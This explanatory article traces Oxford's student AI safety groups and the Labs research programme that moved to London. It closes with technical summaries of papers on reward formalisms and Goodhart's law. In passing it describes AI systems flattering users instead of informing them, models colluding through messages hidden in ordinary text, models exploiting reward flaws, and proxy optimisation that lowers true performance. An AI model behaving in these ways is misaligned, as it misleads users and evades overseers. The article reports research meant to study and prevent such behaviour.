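# Student-run AI safety groups and research programmes at the University of Oxford

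## What are Oxford's student AI safety groups, and how did they begin?

Oxford's student AI safety groups are societies and research programmes that have formed around the University of Oxford since January 2022. They introduce students to AI safety, the research and policy work aimed at preventing serious harm from advanced AI systems, and place some of them on research projects under more experienced supervisors. The earliest group began inside the Oxford Artificial Intelligence Society (OxAI), a general society for students interested in AI. In 2024 the group's organisers left OxAI and formed the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI). A research programme that grew from the first group has since moved to London. A separate organisation, the Future Impact Group (FIG), places part-time researchers on projects in philosophy and policy.

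### Background

Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. This is difficult partly because of how developers train such systems. In reinforcement learning, they reward some of a system's actions so that it learns to collect more reward, but the reward can be a poor measure of what they want. A system rewarded for pleasing answers may learn to please people when it should inform them. Even if the reward is well chosen, the system may learn a different goal that happened to earn reward during training, and keep pursuing it in situations where it no longer matches the intended one.

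AI safety also includes governance, meaning the laws, company rules and international agreements that shape how people build and use AI. OAISI's organisers call the subject "sociotechnical" in *About Us* and support both technical and governance work. They concentrate on catastrophic risks, a narrower focus than "AI safety" might suggest to a newcomer.

Effective altruism is a movement, with early roots in Oxford, whose members use evidence and argument to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. Many of them rank risks from advanced AI among the most important problems, often because they accept longtermism, the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority of our time. The movement's student group at the university, Oxford University Effective Altruism, mainly aims to help students towards high-impact careers and give them a lively social life. According to *AI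 Safety University Organizing*, a guide to the opinions of organisers at 13 universities' groups, the number of university AI safety groups rose from nearly zero to about 70 within a few years, and many split off from effective altruism groups. Oxford's founders did not form theirs this way.

Oxford has had both student societies and university research groups in this field. Academics run the research groups, and research is their job. According to the *FHI Final Report*, Nick Bostrom, a professor, founded the Future of Humanity Institute in 2005 as a research group of philosophers, computer scientists and mathematicians. It closed in 2024. A current example is the AI Governance Initiative, which is part of the university's Martin School. Robert Trager, a social scientist, and Michael Osborne, a specialist in machine learning, lead it together, according to its *About* page.

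OxAI is a society run by students. Oxford SU, the students' union, lists its officers, who include a president, a secretary, a treasurer and the leaders of several teams, among them a Safety and Governance Lead. The society's duties to the university are modest and administrative. Every year, for example, its officers fill in a health and safety questionnaire that the union wrote with the university's safety office and the Proctors' Office, which handles student discipline (Oxford SU, *Risk Assessments Guide*). A society has no research staff, so organisers who want members to do research have to find supervisors elsewhere. Organisers also have to find their own successors before they graduate.

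### The organisations and their names

The names are easy to confuse. "OxAI Safety Hub" was a student group and "AI Safety Hub" was a separate organisation, but the two had close ties, and the student group's founders gave an AI Safety Hub email address for questions about their group. "Labs" is even more confusing, because the student group used the word in 2022 for its supervised research projects, AI Safety Hub used it for the programme that followed, and OxAI has its own Labs team.

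| Organisation | Began | What it is | Connection with the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| OxAI Safety Hub, later the OxAI Safety and Governance team | January 2022 | Student AI safety group inside OxAI | Its organisers formed OAISI in 2024 |
| AI Safety Hub | 2022 | Separate organisation that ran the Labs research programme | Labs grew from the student group's projects |
| Future Impact Group (FIG) | 2023 | Part-time, mostly remote research fellowships | Separate from OxAI and from Labs |
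| LASR Labs (London AI Safety Research Labs) | 2024 | Full-time research programme in London | Continues AI Safety Hub Labs under a new name |
| Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI) | Summer 2024 | Independent student-run group in Oxford | Continues the OxAI Safety and Governance team |

Most of these dates come from the organisers themselves. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, also refers to support it gave AI Safety Hub in September 2022. An advertisement by LASR Labs (2024) describes its programme as "previously run as AI Safety Hub Labs". The terms for participants changed with the move to LASR Labs. In the summer of 2023 they could work part-time or full-time, and AI Safety Hub (2023) could not pay them; a year later they worked full-time from a London office. LASR Labs is now recruiting for a 13-week round that starts in January 2027.

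FIG began differently. *Our Vision for FIG*, by Mehta and Dawes, says that Suryansh Mehta set it up in 2023 to help people work on large problems without moving city or giving up a job. Its early recruitment still used an Oxford name. Mehta was the contact for places with the Oxford Group on AI Policy (OxGAP), whose researchers offered students short, well-defined policy projects.

### How the first group worked

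The founders of the 2022 group wanted more and better technically skilled people to take up careers in AI safety research. They described their method that September in *Establishing Oxford’s AI Safety Student Group*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. A student would typically hear a talk, stay for the social afterwards, join a reading course and then, if still interested, work on a supervised research project.

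Students could attend the talks without any commitment, and the founders came to think that much of the value came from the friendly socials afterwards. Many of the audience stayed for these, where students could meet others with the same interest. The reading course, which required more commitment, was AGI Safety Fundamentals. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work that people can.) Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, wrote the curriculum. The effective altruism group in Cambridge ran the course online, and groups at other universities could run it themselves.

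In the version of the course used at the start of 2022, participants read for eight weeks and met weekly for an hour and a half in groups of four to six, each with a facilitator. Roughly the first half of the course covered reasons for worrying about advanced AI, such as how a system might acquire goals its developers never intended. The second half covered proposed remedies, including training systems on human feedback, breaking hard tasks into parts that people can check, and looking inside neural networks to find out how they work. A week on governance followed, then a project. Participants didn't need to know machine learning beforehand.

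Students went on to research only after the course. The founders thought their Labs projects worked well because they took only about an hour of an expert supervisor's time each week. That is an advantage if, as they suspected, the field is short of experienced supervisors.

The group deliberately put the reading course before research projects. Projects are popular with machine learning students, who want research experience whatever the topic. The organisers feared that starting with projects would use scarce supervision on people who mainly wanted to make AI systems more powerful, and teach them useful skills for doing so. They expected eight weeks of reading about risk to put most of those people off. But the course also loses students who would rather build something than discuss readings, some of whom might have come to care about safety by working on it. Organisers elsewhere have argued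 for starting with practical work for that reason. The Oxford group had no trial of the opposite order for comparison, so it could not tell which loss was greater.

### Why an AI society

The founders considered launching inside OxAI one of their better decisions. They found that publicity aimed at people interested in AI reached a much larger technical audience than earlier publicity aimed at people interested in effective altruism or longtermism. They were also surprised by how easily they could interest students in AI safety without mentioning either.

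A poster about AI safety is more clearly relevant to computer science students than one about effective altruism, and an AI society already has such students on its mailing list. Being hosted by an AI society may also have spared the group some distrust, though the founders did not make this argument. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of AI models at Harvard, compared academics' wariness of the AI safety community to the suspicion people feel towards someone recruiting for a religion. A talk from the university's AI society is less likely to arouse that suspicion than one from a movement with a moral programme.

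The Oxford founders changed both the host and the advertising, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the difference. They also published no attendance figures for the earlier outreach they compared with their own. A case from the United States suggests that the advertising contributed a good deal. In the same spring, the effective altruism group at Georgia Tech ran the same reading course for 33 people, about 30 of whom had had no earlier contact with the group. Its organisers had stressed current deep learning research in their publicity and offered a free book. They reached technical students under an effective altruism name, apparently because they talked about AI.

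The group kept its ties with effective altruism despite its choice of host. The course came from an effective altruism group, and the founders published their account on the movement's forum. Open Philanthropy classed its grant for the OxAI Safety Hub under growing the effective altruism community. Students could attend a talk without having heard of the movement, but anyone who stayed would soon encounter it.

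### What the founders counted

For the months from January to September 2022, *Establishing Oxford’s AI Safety Student Group* contains three sets of figures, all from the founders.

They held nine speaker events, each attended by between 24 and 73 people. That implies a total attendance of between 265 and 608, counting people again each time they came. According to survey data, an average of 69% of the audience had a STEM background. The founders did not report how many attendees answered the survey. If regulars were more likely to answer than people who came once, the 69% would reflect regulars more than the audience as a whole.

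Sixty-five people signed up for the reading course, in 11 cohorts of about six, close to the size the course's designers recommended. About 37 of them (57%) had STEM backgrounds. Signing up takes little effort, and the founders did not report how many finished the course or changed their plans because of it.

The share of STEM students was lower on the course than at the talks, which counts against the model, since steps that selected for technical students should have raised it. The gap may mean little, because the numbers are small and the founders did not explain how they arrived at the figure for the course. A course that requires no machine learning might also attract humanities students who would skip a technical talk. STEM is also a loose measure of what the founders were looking for, since it includes chemists who have never programmed and excludes philosophers who have taught themselves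 to train neural networks. Judging whether 69% is high would also require knowing the share of STEM students at Oxford, or at the effective altruism group's events.

At least two participants in that summer's MLAB, a machine learning bootcamp in Berkeley, California, had never come across AI safety or effective altruism before they attended the Oxford group's events in the spring. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, ran the bootcamp to teach practical skills for alignment research. According to Redwood's *Apply to the second ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB 2) in Berkeley*, the organisers wanted people who already programmed well and had about a year of university-level applied mathematics. In the previous round, participants had programmed in pairs for about eight hours a day and built working versions of language models such as GPT-2 from scratch. That round had many more applicants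 than places, and Redwood planned for about 40 participants in the summer of 2022.

So at least two Oxford students went from first encountering the subject to winning a place on a demanding course within a few months. Two out of about 40 is a fair share for a group that had existed for half a year. Redwood Research also strongly favoured applicants who wanted to work on alignment or in some other part of effective altruism, which suggests that these students intended to work in one of those areas, as well as being interested. Two is still a small number, and the founders chose to report it because it was a success. Students able to win such a place might well have found the field another way a year later. The places also don't show whether the group achieved its founders' stated aim, which was careers, because a bootcamp is only training.

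Attendance measures interest, which may not lead to anything further. Organisers at the University of British Columbia had fuller figures but faced the same difficulty. Their events drew more than 30 people on average, and more than 50 people joined their programmes in the first academic year, far more than the one to three enthusiasts they had hoped for. Yet *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group* reports that they could not say clearly how the group had affected participants' careers. Their best guess was that the effect was significant but not huge. To measure it better, organisers would have to follow up with the same people a year or two later, and ideally compare them with similar students who had applied but not been accepted.

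### The founders' change of mind

The founders soon added a note at the top of *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* saying that they no longer agreed with everything in the post and had changed their objectives and thinking "significantly". The post had summarised a longer public document of their reflections and recommendations. When a reader pointed out that the link to it no longer worked, the founders replied that they had decided after posting to make the document private, and invited anyone interested to write to them.

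The founders did not say in the note which parts they had come to reject, but two footnotes give some indication. In one, they wrote that they were reconsidering their working objective, the number and quality of technical people going into AI safety research, and did not necessarily endorse it. They kept the method of starting from an objective and working backwards to activities. This is a significant concession because every step of their model followed from that objective. If the field needed policy researchers just as badly, or needed a few people with unusually good judgement more than a steady supply of programmers, then maximising a technical audience was the wrong aim.

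In the other footnote, the founders conceded that addressing people "interested in AI" had created a self-selection effect, which reduced the diversity of thought among those who came. They said they were working to improve this. People who already find AI exciting are easy to reach through an AI society, but they tend to share assumptions about the technology. The lawyers, historians and sceptics who might question those assumptions do not join its mailing list. Reaching them would probably have lowered the share of STEM students, which the founders had used to show that their approach worked.

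The group kept using this model after its founders had lost confidence in it. A student who led the group in a later year followed much the same plan of talks, socials, reading groups and small research projects, and afterwards regretted not having examined it more closely. This organiser thought the talks in particular took more effort than they were worth. The most committed members were happy to come to a social without a talk first, which fits what the founders had noticed in 2022. The later leader would have kept two or three talks as a way in for newcomers and put the rest of that effort into socials.

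The organisers ended the arrangement with OxAI in the summer of 2024, when the Safety and Governance team became OAISI, with Nick Marsh and Gracie Green as co-founders, according to OAISI's *Current members*. They made the change because they thought Oxford's AI safety community would benefit from an organisation devoted to supporting research and education in the subject. They also believed that many people in Oxford who could do such work had not yet encountered the field or were not working in it. An earlier version of OAISI's statement of these reasons singled out undergraduates as the part of the community most in need of support. The current version omits this, and the group now describes itself as serving researchers as well as students.

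## How did AI Safety Hub Labs work, and what became of it?

Labs gave a team of newcomers one AI safety question, a more senior researcher to advise them and about three months to write a paper.

### The first projects, in 2022

Little is known about the individual projects of 2022. The founders' public summary does not list their questions, supervisors or results, and the longer document that might have done so is private. An organiser who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as Wilkin1234 wrote that the Oxford projects had worked well for students "later in the pipeline", presumably those who had already done the reading course. The organiser also thought such projects help less confident students realise they can contribute to safety research.

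Some Oxford students may have been paid for this work. In June 2022 the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker within the effective altruism movement, awarded Julia Karbing $60,000 for paid internships in which "promising Oxford students" would try out supervised AI safety research, according to *April 2023*, a report on the fund's grants (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). Karbing went on to direct AI Safety Hub, as Open Philanthropy noted when it funded the new organisation. It is unclear whether these internships were the student group's Labs projects or a separate scheme. If they were the same, participants were paid in 2022 but not in 2023.

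### A project from start to finish

Under AI Safety Hub, participants rated the available projects, and the organisers formed teams based on their preferences. LASR Labs later reported that everyone in 2023 got one of their top-rated projects.

A team's research question often came from existing work. Francis Rhys Ward, who was doing a doctorate in AI safety at Imperial College London, had written a paper with colleagues that defined deception by AI systems in terms of the systems' beliefs and intentions. His Labs team of five left intentions for later work and studied how to test for beliefs in language models. Another team took a published method for detecting whether a model internally represents a sentence as true and tried to explain why it works. A team that starts from existing work doesn't have to spend its first month looking for a problem. Its supervisor also knows the background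 well enough to judge progress quickly, which matters if they meet for only an hour a week.

The team worked by itself between meetings. AI Safety Hub managed the project but did not describe in detail how it did so. LASR Labs was more specific about the 2024 round, in which it offered help with machine learning skills, pair programming, reading groups, talks and career coaching, all of them optional. The only compulsory part was "accountability", which presumably meant regular checks that a team was keeping to its plan.

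AI Safety Hub set participants the goal of finishing with a preprint, a paper posted online before peer review, in the style of a machine learning conference or workshop. Workshops are smaller meetings attached to the big conferences, and they suit a project of this length because they usually have a lighter review process and welcome early results. A team could post a preprint without anyone's approval, so it could reach the goal even if every workshop rejected its paper.

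The 2023 round had five teams, two of five people and three of four, who worked part-time or full-time for 12 weeks in the summer. Two teams studied rewards and interacting agents, and the other three studied language models. AI Safety Hub named the 22 participants but not their universities, so the number of Oxford students among them is unknown. It described the programme as one for early-career researchers and did not mention Oxford. Open Philanthropy's grant notice, *AI Safety Hub Safety Labs*, refers to the participants as students, but not as Oxford students. By 2023, Labs was no longer clearly an Oxford student programme, though it had come from one.

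### How much expert time does a project take?

The argument for this format depends on supervisors being scarce, as the founders suspected. Many people want to try AI safety research, but far fewer can tell them whether a question is worth asking or a result is believable, so a programme should get as much as it can from each hour of an expert's time.

The founders estimated that a project would take one hour of a supervisor's time a week, which comes to 12 hours over 12 weeks, or 3 hours per participant in a team of four. At that rate, the 2023 round would have taken 60 supervisor hours for 22 people, or about 2.7 hours each. Supervising each of the 22 individually for an hour a week would have taken 264 hours. If all four members of a team worked 40 hours a week, they would put in 1,920 hours over the project, or 160 for every supervisor hour.

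The estimate comes from the 2022 projects, and AI Safety Hub did not report how long supervisors spent in 2023. It also seems to cover only the weekly routine. Someone also has to turn a broad interest into a question that newcomers can answer in three months, read drafts, and deal with reviewers' comments, which may arrive long after the programme has finished. Two of the five papers were still under review when AI Safety Hub announced the results. If a supervisor spent 10 hours preparing the project and another 10 on drafts, the total would rise from 12 hours to 32, or from 3 hours per participant to 8. Those extra hours are only a guess, but the real figure could easily be more than double the estimate. A participant in the 2024 round, whom LASR Labs quoted in a later advertisement, praised a supervisor for being "very hands-on", which suggests more than an hour a week.

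Sharing a supervisor still saves time under the less favourable assumption, because a single student with the same preparation and help with drafts would need the full 32 hours. Most of the saving comes from putting four people on one question, so there would still be a saving even if the founders' estimate were far off. But each student gets less individual attention. A paper with four or five junior authors is also weaker evidence of what any one of them can do, which matters to anyone hoping to use it to get a job.

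Management probably took more time than anything else the estimate leaves out. One organiser working full-time for the 12 weeks of the 2023 round would have spent 480 hours on it, not counting recruitment and fundraising. That is about 22 hours per participant, eight times as much as the supervisors' weekly meetings. Management takes up organisers' time rather than experts', but this is an advantage only if organisers are easier to find than supervisors. AI Safety Hub was looking for both when it began preparing for 2024.

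The experience of MATS, a larger programme that pairs junior researchers with mentors, suggests that organisation is a constraint. Caleb Parikh, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, discussed MATS in the grants report by Bergal and colleagues. It had many more qualified applicants than places, as one would expect if mentors are scarce. But Parikh was puzzled that more research organisations did not run larger internship programmes, since their own staff could be the mentors. His best guess was that MATS was much better at supporting participants than an organisation running a small programme for the first time. If he is right, some experts are willing to supervise but have no one to run a programme around them, and AI Safety Hub was useful for filling that gap as much as for saving supervisors' time.

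The arithmetic also counts participants' time as free. In 2023 AI Safety Hub could not pay participants, citing "funding constraints". It did not say what caused them, but the timing fits a wider shortage. The Long-Term Future Fund raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022, when less money became available for projects of this kind. Its managers calculated that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants they had made earlier that year.

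Twelve unpaid weeks are much harder for a student who needs a summer job to pay next year's rent than for someone with savings, family support or a doctoral stipend that continues over the summer. The part-time option would have helped some of these students, but their research would have been slower. AI Safety Hub published nothing about who had been unable to take part. At least one participant was not a beginner. Felix Hofstätter, a member of the deception team, had received a six-month research stipend from the Long-Term Future Fund in November 2022.

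At the £11,000 stipend that LASR Labs later settled on, paying all 22 participants in 2023 would have cost £242,000. Open Philanthropy's £37,359 grant to AI Safety Hub for Labs would have covered three of those stipends.

### The move to London

LASR Labs began recruiting under its new name in the spring of 2024. Its advertisement described the advantages of its new base, the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA), but did not explain the move. LISA was a shared office that had opened in September 2023, as Fox, Brozowski and colleagues reported in *Announcing the London Initiative for Safe AI (LISA)*. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, and several training programmes already worked there. Participants would sit near professional researchers, which a summer project for students could not easily offer.

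The organisation running the programme had also changed. By October 2024, LASR Labs was one of the projects of Arcadia Impact, a charity that also supported effective altruism groups in London (Good Ventures' grant notice *Arcadia Impact*, 2024). Erin Robertson, a co-director and founder of the charity, ran LASR Labs there (Coefficient Giving's staff profile *Erin Robertson*).

The terms for participants changed in stages, as successive advertisements show.

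| Round | Length and dates | Commitment | Team size | Support for participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 (AI Safety Hub Labs) | 12 weeks, summer | Part-time or full-time | 3 to 5 | Unpaid |
| Summer 2024 | 12 weeks, 1 July to 20 September | Full-time in London | 4 | Travel expenses, weekday lunch and dinner |
| Spring 2025 | 13 weeks, 10 February to 9 May | Full-time in London | 3 to 4 | £11,000, food and travel |
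| Summer 2025 | 13 weeks, 28 July to 24 October | Full-time in London | 3 to 4 | £11,000, food and travel |
| Summer 2026 | 13 weeks, 20 July to 16 October | Full-time in London | 3 to 4 | £11,000, food and travel |
| Early 2027 | 13 weeks, 11 January to 9 April | Full-time in London | 3 to 4 | £15,000, food and flights |

The 2024 conditions were harder for some people than those of the year before. LASR Labs had withdrawn the part-time option and required everyone to be in London, but the advertisement listed no stipend. Free meals were little help to people who had to rent a room in the city for three months. The spring 2025 round removed much of that difficulty by offering a stipend of about £850 a week, meant to cover living expenses in London. The £15,000 stipend for early 2027 works out at about £1,150 a week. People who could only spare evenings or weekends still could not take part.

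The later dates are also awkward for students. The 2024 round fitted inside Oxford's summer vacation, but the spring 2025 round overlapped with two terms, and the summer 2026 round ended after the autumn term had begun. An Oxford undergraduate would have to interrupt a degree to attend the round that starts in January 2027. LASR Labs reports that some undergraduates do take part, alongside engineers with a decade at Google and people with doctorates in chemistry or physics who had never worked on AI safety. In 2022 the Oxford organisers wanted students to find out whether research suited them, but the programme is now mainly for people who hope to join a technical AI safety team within a year.

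By 2024 admission had become more formal than one would expect of a student project, with an application form, a technical test and an interview. LASR Labs wanted strong quantitative skills and at least some machine learning, and expected successful applicants to have, for example, worked in industry or started a doctorate. People applied before they knew who would supervise them, because the organisers planned to settle the list of supervisors up to a month after the deadline.

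LASR Labs also gave participants more time to choose a project. In the first week of the 2024 round, they were to study and criticise about 12 possible projects before stating their preferences. The aim was to develop "research taste", the ability to recognise promising questions. The organisers thought this usually takes years to acquire. From 2025 they added a week to the programme for this stage, called it "week 0", and cut the list to "a handful" of projects. A week is a short time to learn such judgement, but it lets participants see the alternatives before they work on one project for three months, and makes them less dependent on a supervisor's enthusiasm. It may also add to supervisors' work if they have to prepare projects that no team chooses.

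The research subjects narrowed over the same period. In 2023 one team wrote a mathematical comparison of ways to specify a task, and another studied learning agents in a simple game. LASR Labs recommended its 2024 round to people "excited about empirical projects", and all five papers from that summer concerned language models. In 2026 LASR Labs required every project to address a concrete threat model, meaning a specific account of how advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. This requirement makes it easier to ask what a project is for, but leaves less room for theory whose use is not yet clear, such as the 2023 work on specifying tasks.

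The original calculation changes once participants are paid. A team of four in the 2027 round will receive £60,000 in stipends. If its supervisor gave only an hour a week for the 12 weeks of research, the programme would be spending £5,000 on stipends for each hour of supervision, before the cost of staff, food and office space. With so much money already committed to a team, it would make sense to pay for more of the supervisor's time, if the supervisor had more time available.

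### The publication record

AI Safety Hub started Labs to help people begin AI safety research, and wrote that it was pleasantly surprised by the quality of the work participants produced in 12 weeks. When it announced the results of the 2023 round, three of the five teams had papers accepted at workshops of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, and the other two teams' papers were under review. By spring 2024, four teams had papers accepted. The fourth paper seems to have been accepted at ICLR, another leading conference, which LASR Labs named alongside the NeurIPS workshops.

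NeurIPS workshops accepted all five papers from 2024, according to LASR Labs. Three were about the internal workings of language models. One of these, *A is for Absorption*, examined a fault in sparse autoencoders, which are tools for breaking a model's internal activity into interpretable parts. *Hidden in Plain Text* was about models that collude by hiding messages in ordinary-looking writing. *Honesty to Subterfuge* was about honest models that begin to exploit flaws in their reward when they can learn from feedback within a conversation.

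A better test came in 2025, when teams had papers accepted at a main conference, where reviewing is stricter than at most workshops. LASR Labs reported in its advertisement for summer 2026 that NeurIPS had accepted half of the papers from the spring 2025 round. In its latest call, for the round that begins in January 2027, LASR Labs counts three papers at the main NeurIPS conference of 2025. One of them was chosen for an oral presentation, which few papers receive. Another paper won a best paper award at a 2025 workshop of ICML, a third leading conference. If all three NeurIPS papers came from the spring round, that round produced six papers.

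These results are good for teams that included people new to the field. Outside reviewers judged the papers, so the results are stronger evidence than the organisers' own opinion would be. For 2023 and 2024, the organisers gave the number of successes out of five. In the latest call, they mention the best results but give no total for the rounds since spring 2025, so readers cannot work out how often teams fail.

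A stipend and a growing reputation probably attract stronger applicants, some of whom could have published without the programme, so better papers don't necessarily mean that it has become better at teaching research. Participants in the 2024 round gave it an average of 9.25 out of 10 when asked how likely they were to recommend it, but they might have learned as much elsewhere.

Reviewers also judge whether a paper is new and sound, which is different from whether it makes advanced AI safer. LASR Labs itself tells applicants that two equally well executed projects can differ enormously in how much they matter, and that choosing the question is often the most valuable decision a team makes. A fixed deadline and a compulsory paper favour questions that a team can finish in 12 weeks. Some important questions fit that limit, but a programme designed this way will tend to pass over those that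 don't.

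## What did the Labs projects on rewards and interacting agents find?

Joar Skalse supervised the 2023 team that compared ways of stating a goal for a learning system, and Lewis Hammond supervised the one that studied how learning systems might collude. Skalse had also mentored an earlier Labs team that studied what happens when a system maximises a reward that is only roughly right.

### How a reward states a goal

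Reinforcement learning needs a goal in mathematical form. The usual choice is a Markov reward, a number that the system receives after each step and that depends only on the state it was in, the action it took and the state it reached. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) compared Markov rewards with 16 alternatives in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*. Of the team's four participants, one also listed an affiliation with Oxford and one with Columbia University.

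Later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones. A discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, sets how much less. The discounted return of a single run is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the reward for the first step, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on. If γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Chance can affect where a run starts and what each action leads to, so the same behaviour can produce different runs. The expected discounted return, written J, is the average of G over all possible runs, weighted by their probability.

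A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Policies can be ranked from best to worst by their values of J, with ties allowed, and this ranking is called a policy ordering. Subramani and colleagues treated the whole ordering, rather than just the best policy, as the task that a reward expresses. Ranking imperfect policies correctly matters because training often fails to find the best one.

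A formalism is a general method of writing down goals, such as Markov rewards. Formalism X can express formalism Y if, in every environment, X can produce every policy ordering that Y can. To prove that X cannot express Y, it is enough to find one environment where Y can produce an ordering that X cannot. The team settled whether X can express Y for all 289 ordered pairs of the 17 formalisms, many by chaining results for other pairs.

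### A task that no Markov reward can express

One of the team's counterexamples, adapted from earlier work by David Abel and colleagues, has two states, here called left and right. In each state the system can take action a or b, and either action moves it to the other state. It is equally likely to start in left or right.

Four policies never randomise: ab, ba, aa and bb, where the first letter is the action taken on the left and the second is the action taken on the right. The task is to alternate between the two actions, so ab and ba should tie for first, and aa and bb should tie for last.

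At every step the system has an equal chance of being in either state, so the expected return of ab is

J(ab) = [r(left, a) + r(right, b)] / 2(1 − γ)

and the other three have the same form. For ab to beat aa, the difference must come from the right-hand state, because the two policies act alike on the left. It follows that r(right, b) must be greater than r(right, a). But ba must also beat bb, and these two act alike on the left as well, so r(right, a) must be greater than r(right, b). Both cannot be true, whatever the rewards and the discount factor.

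The reward for an action on the right cannot depend on what the system does on the left, but the task requires it to. Other formalisms avoid this problem. A reward machine tracks some of the history and changes the reward accordingly. It can store the last action and give a reward of 1 whenever the next one is different. If γ is 0.9, the alternating policies then score 9, since the first step gives no reward, and the repeating ones score 0.

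Another solution is to apply a function to the expected return. Suppose a on the left and b on the right each earn −1, and the other two combinations earn +1. With γ = 0.9, ab scores −10, ba scores +10, and aa and bb score 0. Taking absolute values gives ab and ba 10 each and leaves aa and bb at 0, which is the required ordering.

A designer could also have added the last action to the state description, and an ordinary Markov reward could then have favoured alternating. The counterexample therefore poses little difficulty for a designer who knows in advance which parts of the history matter. It is a bigger problem for reward learning, in which people judge a system's attempts and a model learns a reward from their judgements. Subramani and colleagues pointed out that many such models take a single step as input and return a single number. If the judges care about a pattern across steps that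 the state does not record, such a model cannot match their judgements, however many it learns from.

### Seventeen formalisms and no overall winner

The team's main result is that each of five formalisms can express a task that the others cannot. The proofs mostly compare the formalisms in pairs, so a task that separates one pair may not separate another.

| Formalism | How it scores a policy | An ordering it cannot produce | One that can produce it |
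|---|---|---|---|
| Limit average reward | Average reward per step over an endless run | One route above another when both end in the same loop | Linear temporal logic |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a run satisfies a logical statement | A strict ranking of three policies that each lead to one fixed run | Limit average reward |
| Reward machines | Expected discounted return, with rewards that can depend on the history | Never leaving a state in first place, with every policy that might leave tied below it | Linear temporal logic |
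| Regularised reinforcement learning | Expected discounted return, adjusted for how the policy spreads its probability over actions | The alternating task | Reward machines |
| Outer nonlinear Markov rewards | A function of the expected discounted return | All policies that sometimes take each of three actions tied above all the rest | Linear temporal logic |

The reward machines row is most obviously relevant to safety, because many safety requirements take the form "never do this". Suppose a system earns 1 for each step on which it stays in a safe state and nothing once it has left for good, with γ at 0.9. A policy that always stays scores 10, and a policy with a one in a thousand chance of leaving at each step scores about 9.9. But over an endless run the second policy is certain to leave eventually, so the temporal logic statement "never leave" is true with probability 1 for the first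 policy and 0 for the second. Discounted rewards cannot produce this jump, because a very small change in a policy can only change its expected return by a very small amount.

Temporal logic has the opposite weakness. A statement is either true or false of a run, so when each policy leads to one fixed run, the statement cannot separate good, acceptable and bad policies. A designer who wants both absolute prohibitions and degrees of success would need to combine methods or accept a compromise.

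When AI Safety Hub announced the project, it wrote that the team had organised the formalisms into a "total preorder" by expressivity. The ranking is a preorder but not a total one, because a total preorder requires every pair to be comparable, and some pairs among these five formalisms are not. The mistake may have come from the policy orderings, which are total preorders in every formalism.

Only one formalism can express every goal, and it does so by listing the desired ordering of policies directly. This is impractical because there are infinitely many policies. Subramani and colleagues suspected that none of the formalisms at the top of their ranking is tractable to optimise in general.

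Some of these tasks may also not be worth expressing. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that anyone whose preferences between gambles meet a few conditions of rationality must rank the gambles by the expected value of a single number assigned to each outcome. If an environment has finitely many possible runs, a number for each complete run is therefore enough to represent such preferences. Subramani and colleagues accepted that people might then doubt whether more expressive formalisms add much.

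One of the paper's examples does violate the rationality conditions. Its goal is for a particular run to have a probability of at least 50%, with no preference for anything higher. The alternating task satisfies the conditions, because one can capture it by giving each complete run a number. It is therefore better evidence that Markov rewards are too narrow, since someone can want a system to alternate without giving up the conditions.

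The comparison considers only exact expression, so a Markov reward that comes very close to the desired ordering still counts as a failure. It also covers only stationary policies, which choose actions based only on the current state. The negative results still hold for policies with memory, but some of the positive ones do not.

The third limit is that the team did not study which formalisms can be optimised in practice. One of their proofs encodes an entire endless run as a single real number and then decodes it, which takes unlimited precision that no computer has. Another may need a separate reward function for every possible transition, which means 400 of them in an environment with 10 states and 4 actions. Restricting such formalisms to make them usable could also change their place in the ranking.

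### What happens when the reward is only roughly right

Even when a Markov reward could express the intended goal, a designer may choose the wrong numbers for it. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. For example, exam marks reflect what students know until the pressure to do well leads some of them to cheat. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) looked for a mathematical explanation of this pattern in learning systems.

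*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) probably came from the Oxford student group's 2022 projects. According to its acknowledgements, Oxford AI Safety Hub Labs conducted and funded the research. In their post introducing the paper, the authors also credited "OxAI Safety Labs" and Skalse's mentoring. They published the post on 16 October 2023, but the five projects AI Safety Hub listed for that year's round do not include this one. Five of the six authors gave an Oxford affiliation. ICLR accepted the paper for its main conference in 2024, a year before the London teams' papers appeared at the main NeurIPS conference.

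The argument starts by representing each policy as a point in space. The point's coordinates, called the policy's occupancy measure, are how often the policy takes each action in each state, giving less weight to later steps. The points for all possible policies fill a region with flat sides, whose corners are policies that never randomise. A policy's expected return is the sum of its coordinates, each multiplied by the matching reward. A reward function therefore defines a direction in the space, and the return rises steadily in that direction.

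Now suppose there are two arrows, one for the true reward and one for the proxy, the imperfect reward that the designer wrote down. Training moves the policy in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest, which in the middle of the region is along the proxy's arrow. If the angle between the arrows is less than 90 degrees, the true return rises too. Eventually the policy reaches a side of the region and can't go any further in that direction. It can still gain proxy reward by sliding along the side, but doing so may lower the true return.

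As a made-up example of the effect, suppose the region is a square from −1 to 1 in both directions, with the policy starting at the centre. The proxy return is 0.3x + y and the true return is −0.5x + y, so the arrows are about 43 degrees apart.

| Position | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|
| Centre (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Top side (0.3, 1) | 1.09 | 0.85 |
| Top right corner (1, 1) | 1.30 | 0.50 |

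The proxy return rises all the way, but the true return falls after the policy reaches the top side. If the angle between the arrows were smaller, the true return might have kept rising, which is why better proxies are safer. More training is riskier because each new side turns the policy further from the proxy's arrow, and after any of these turns it may move against the true reward.

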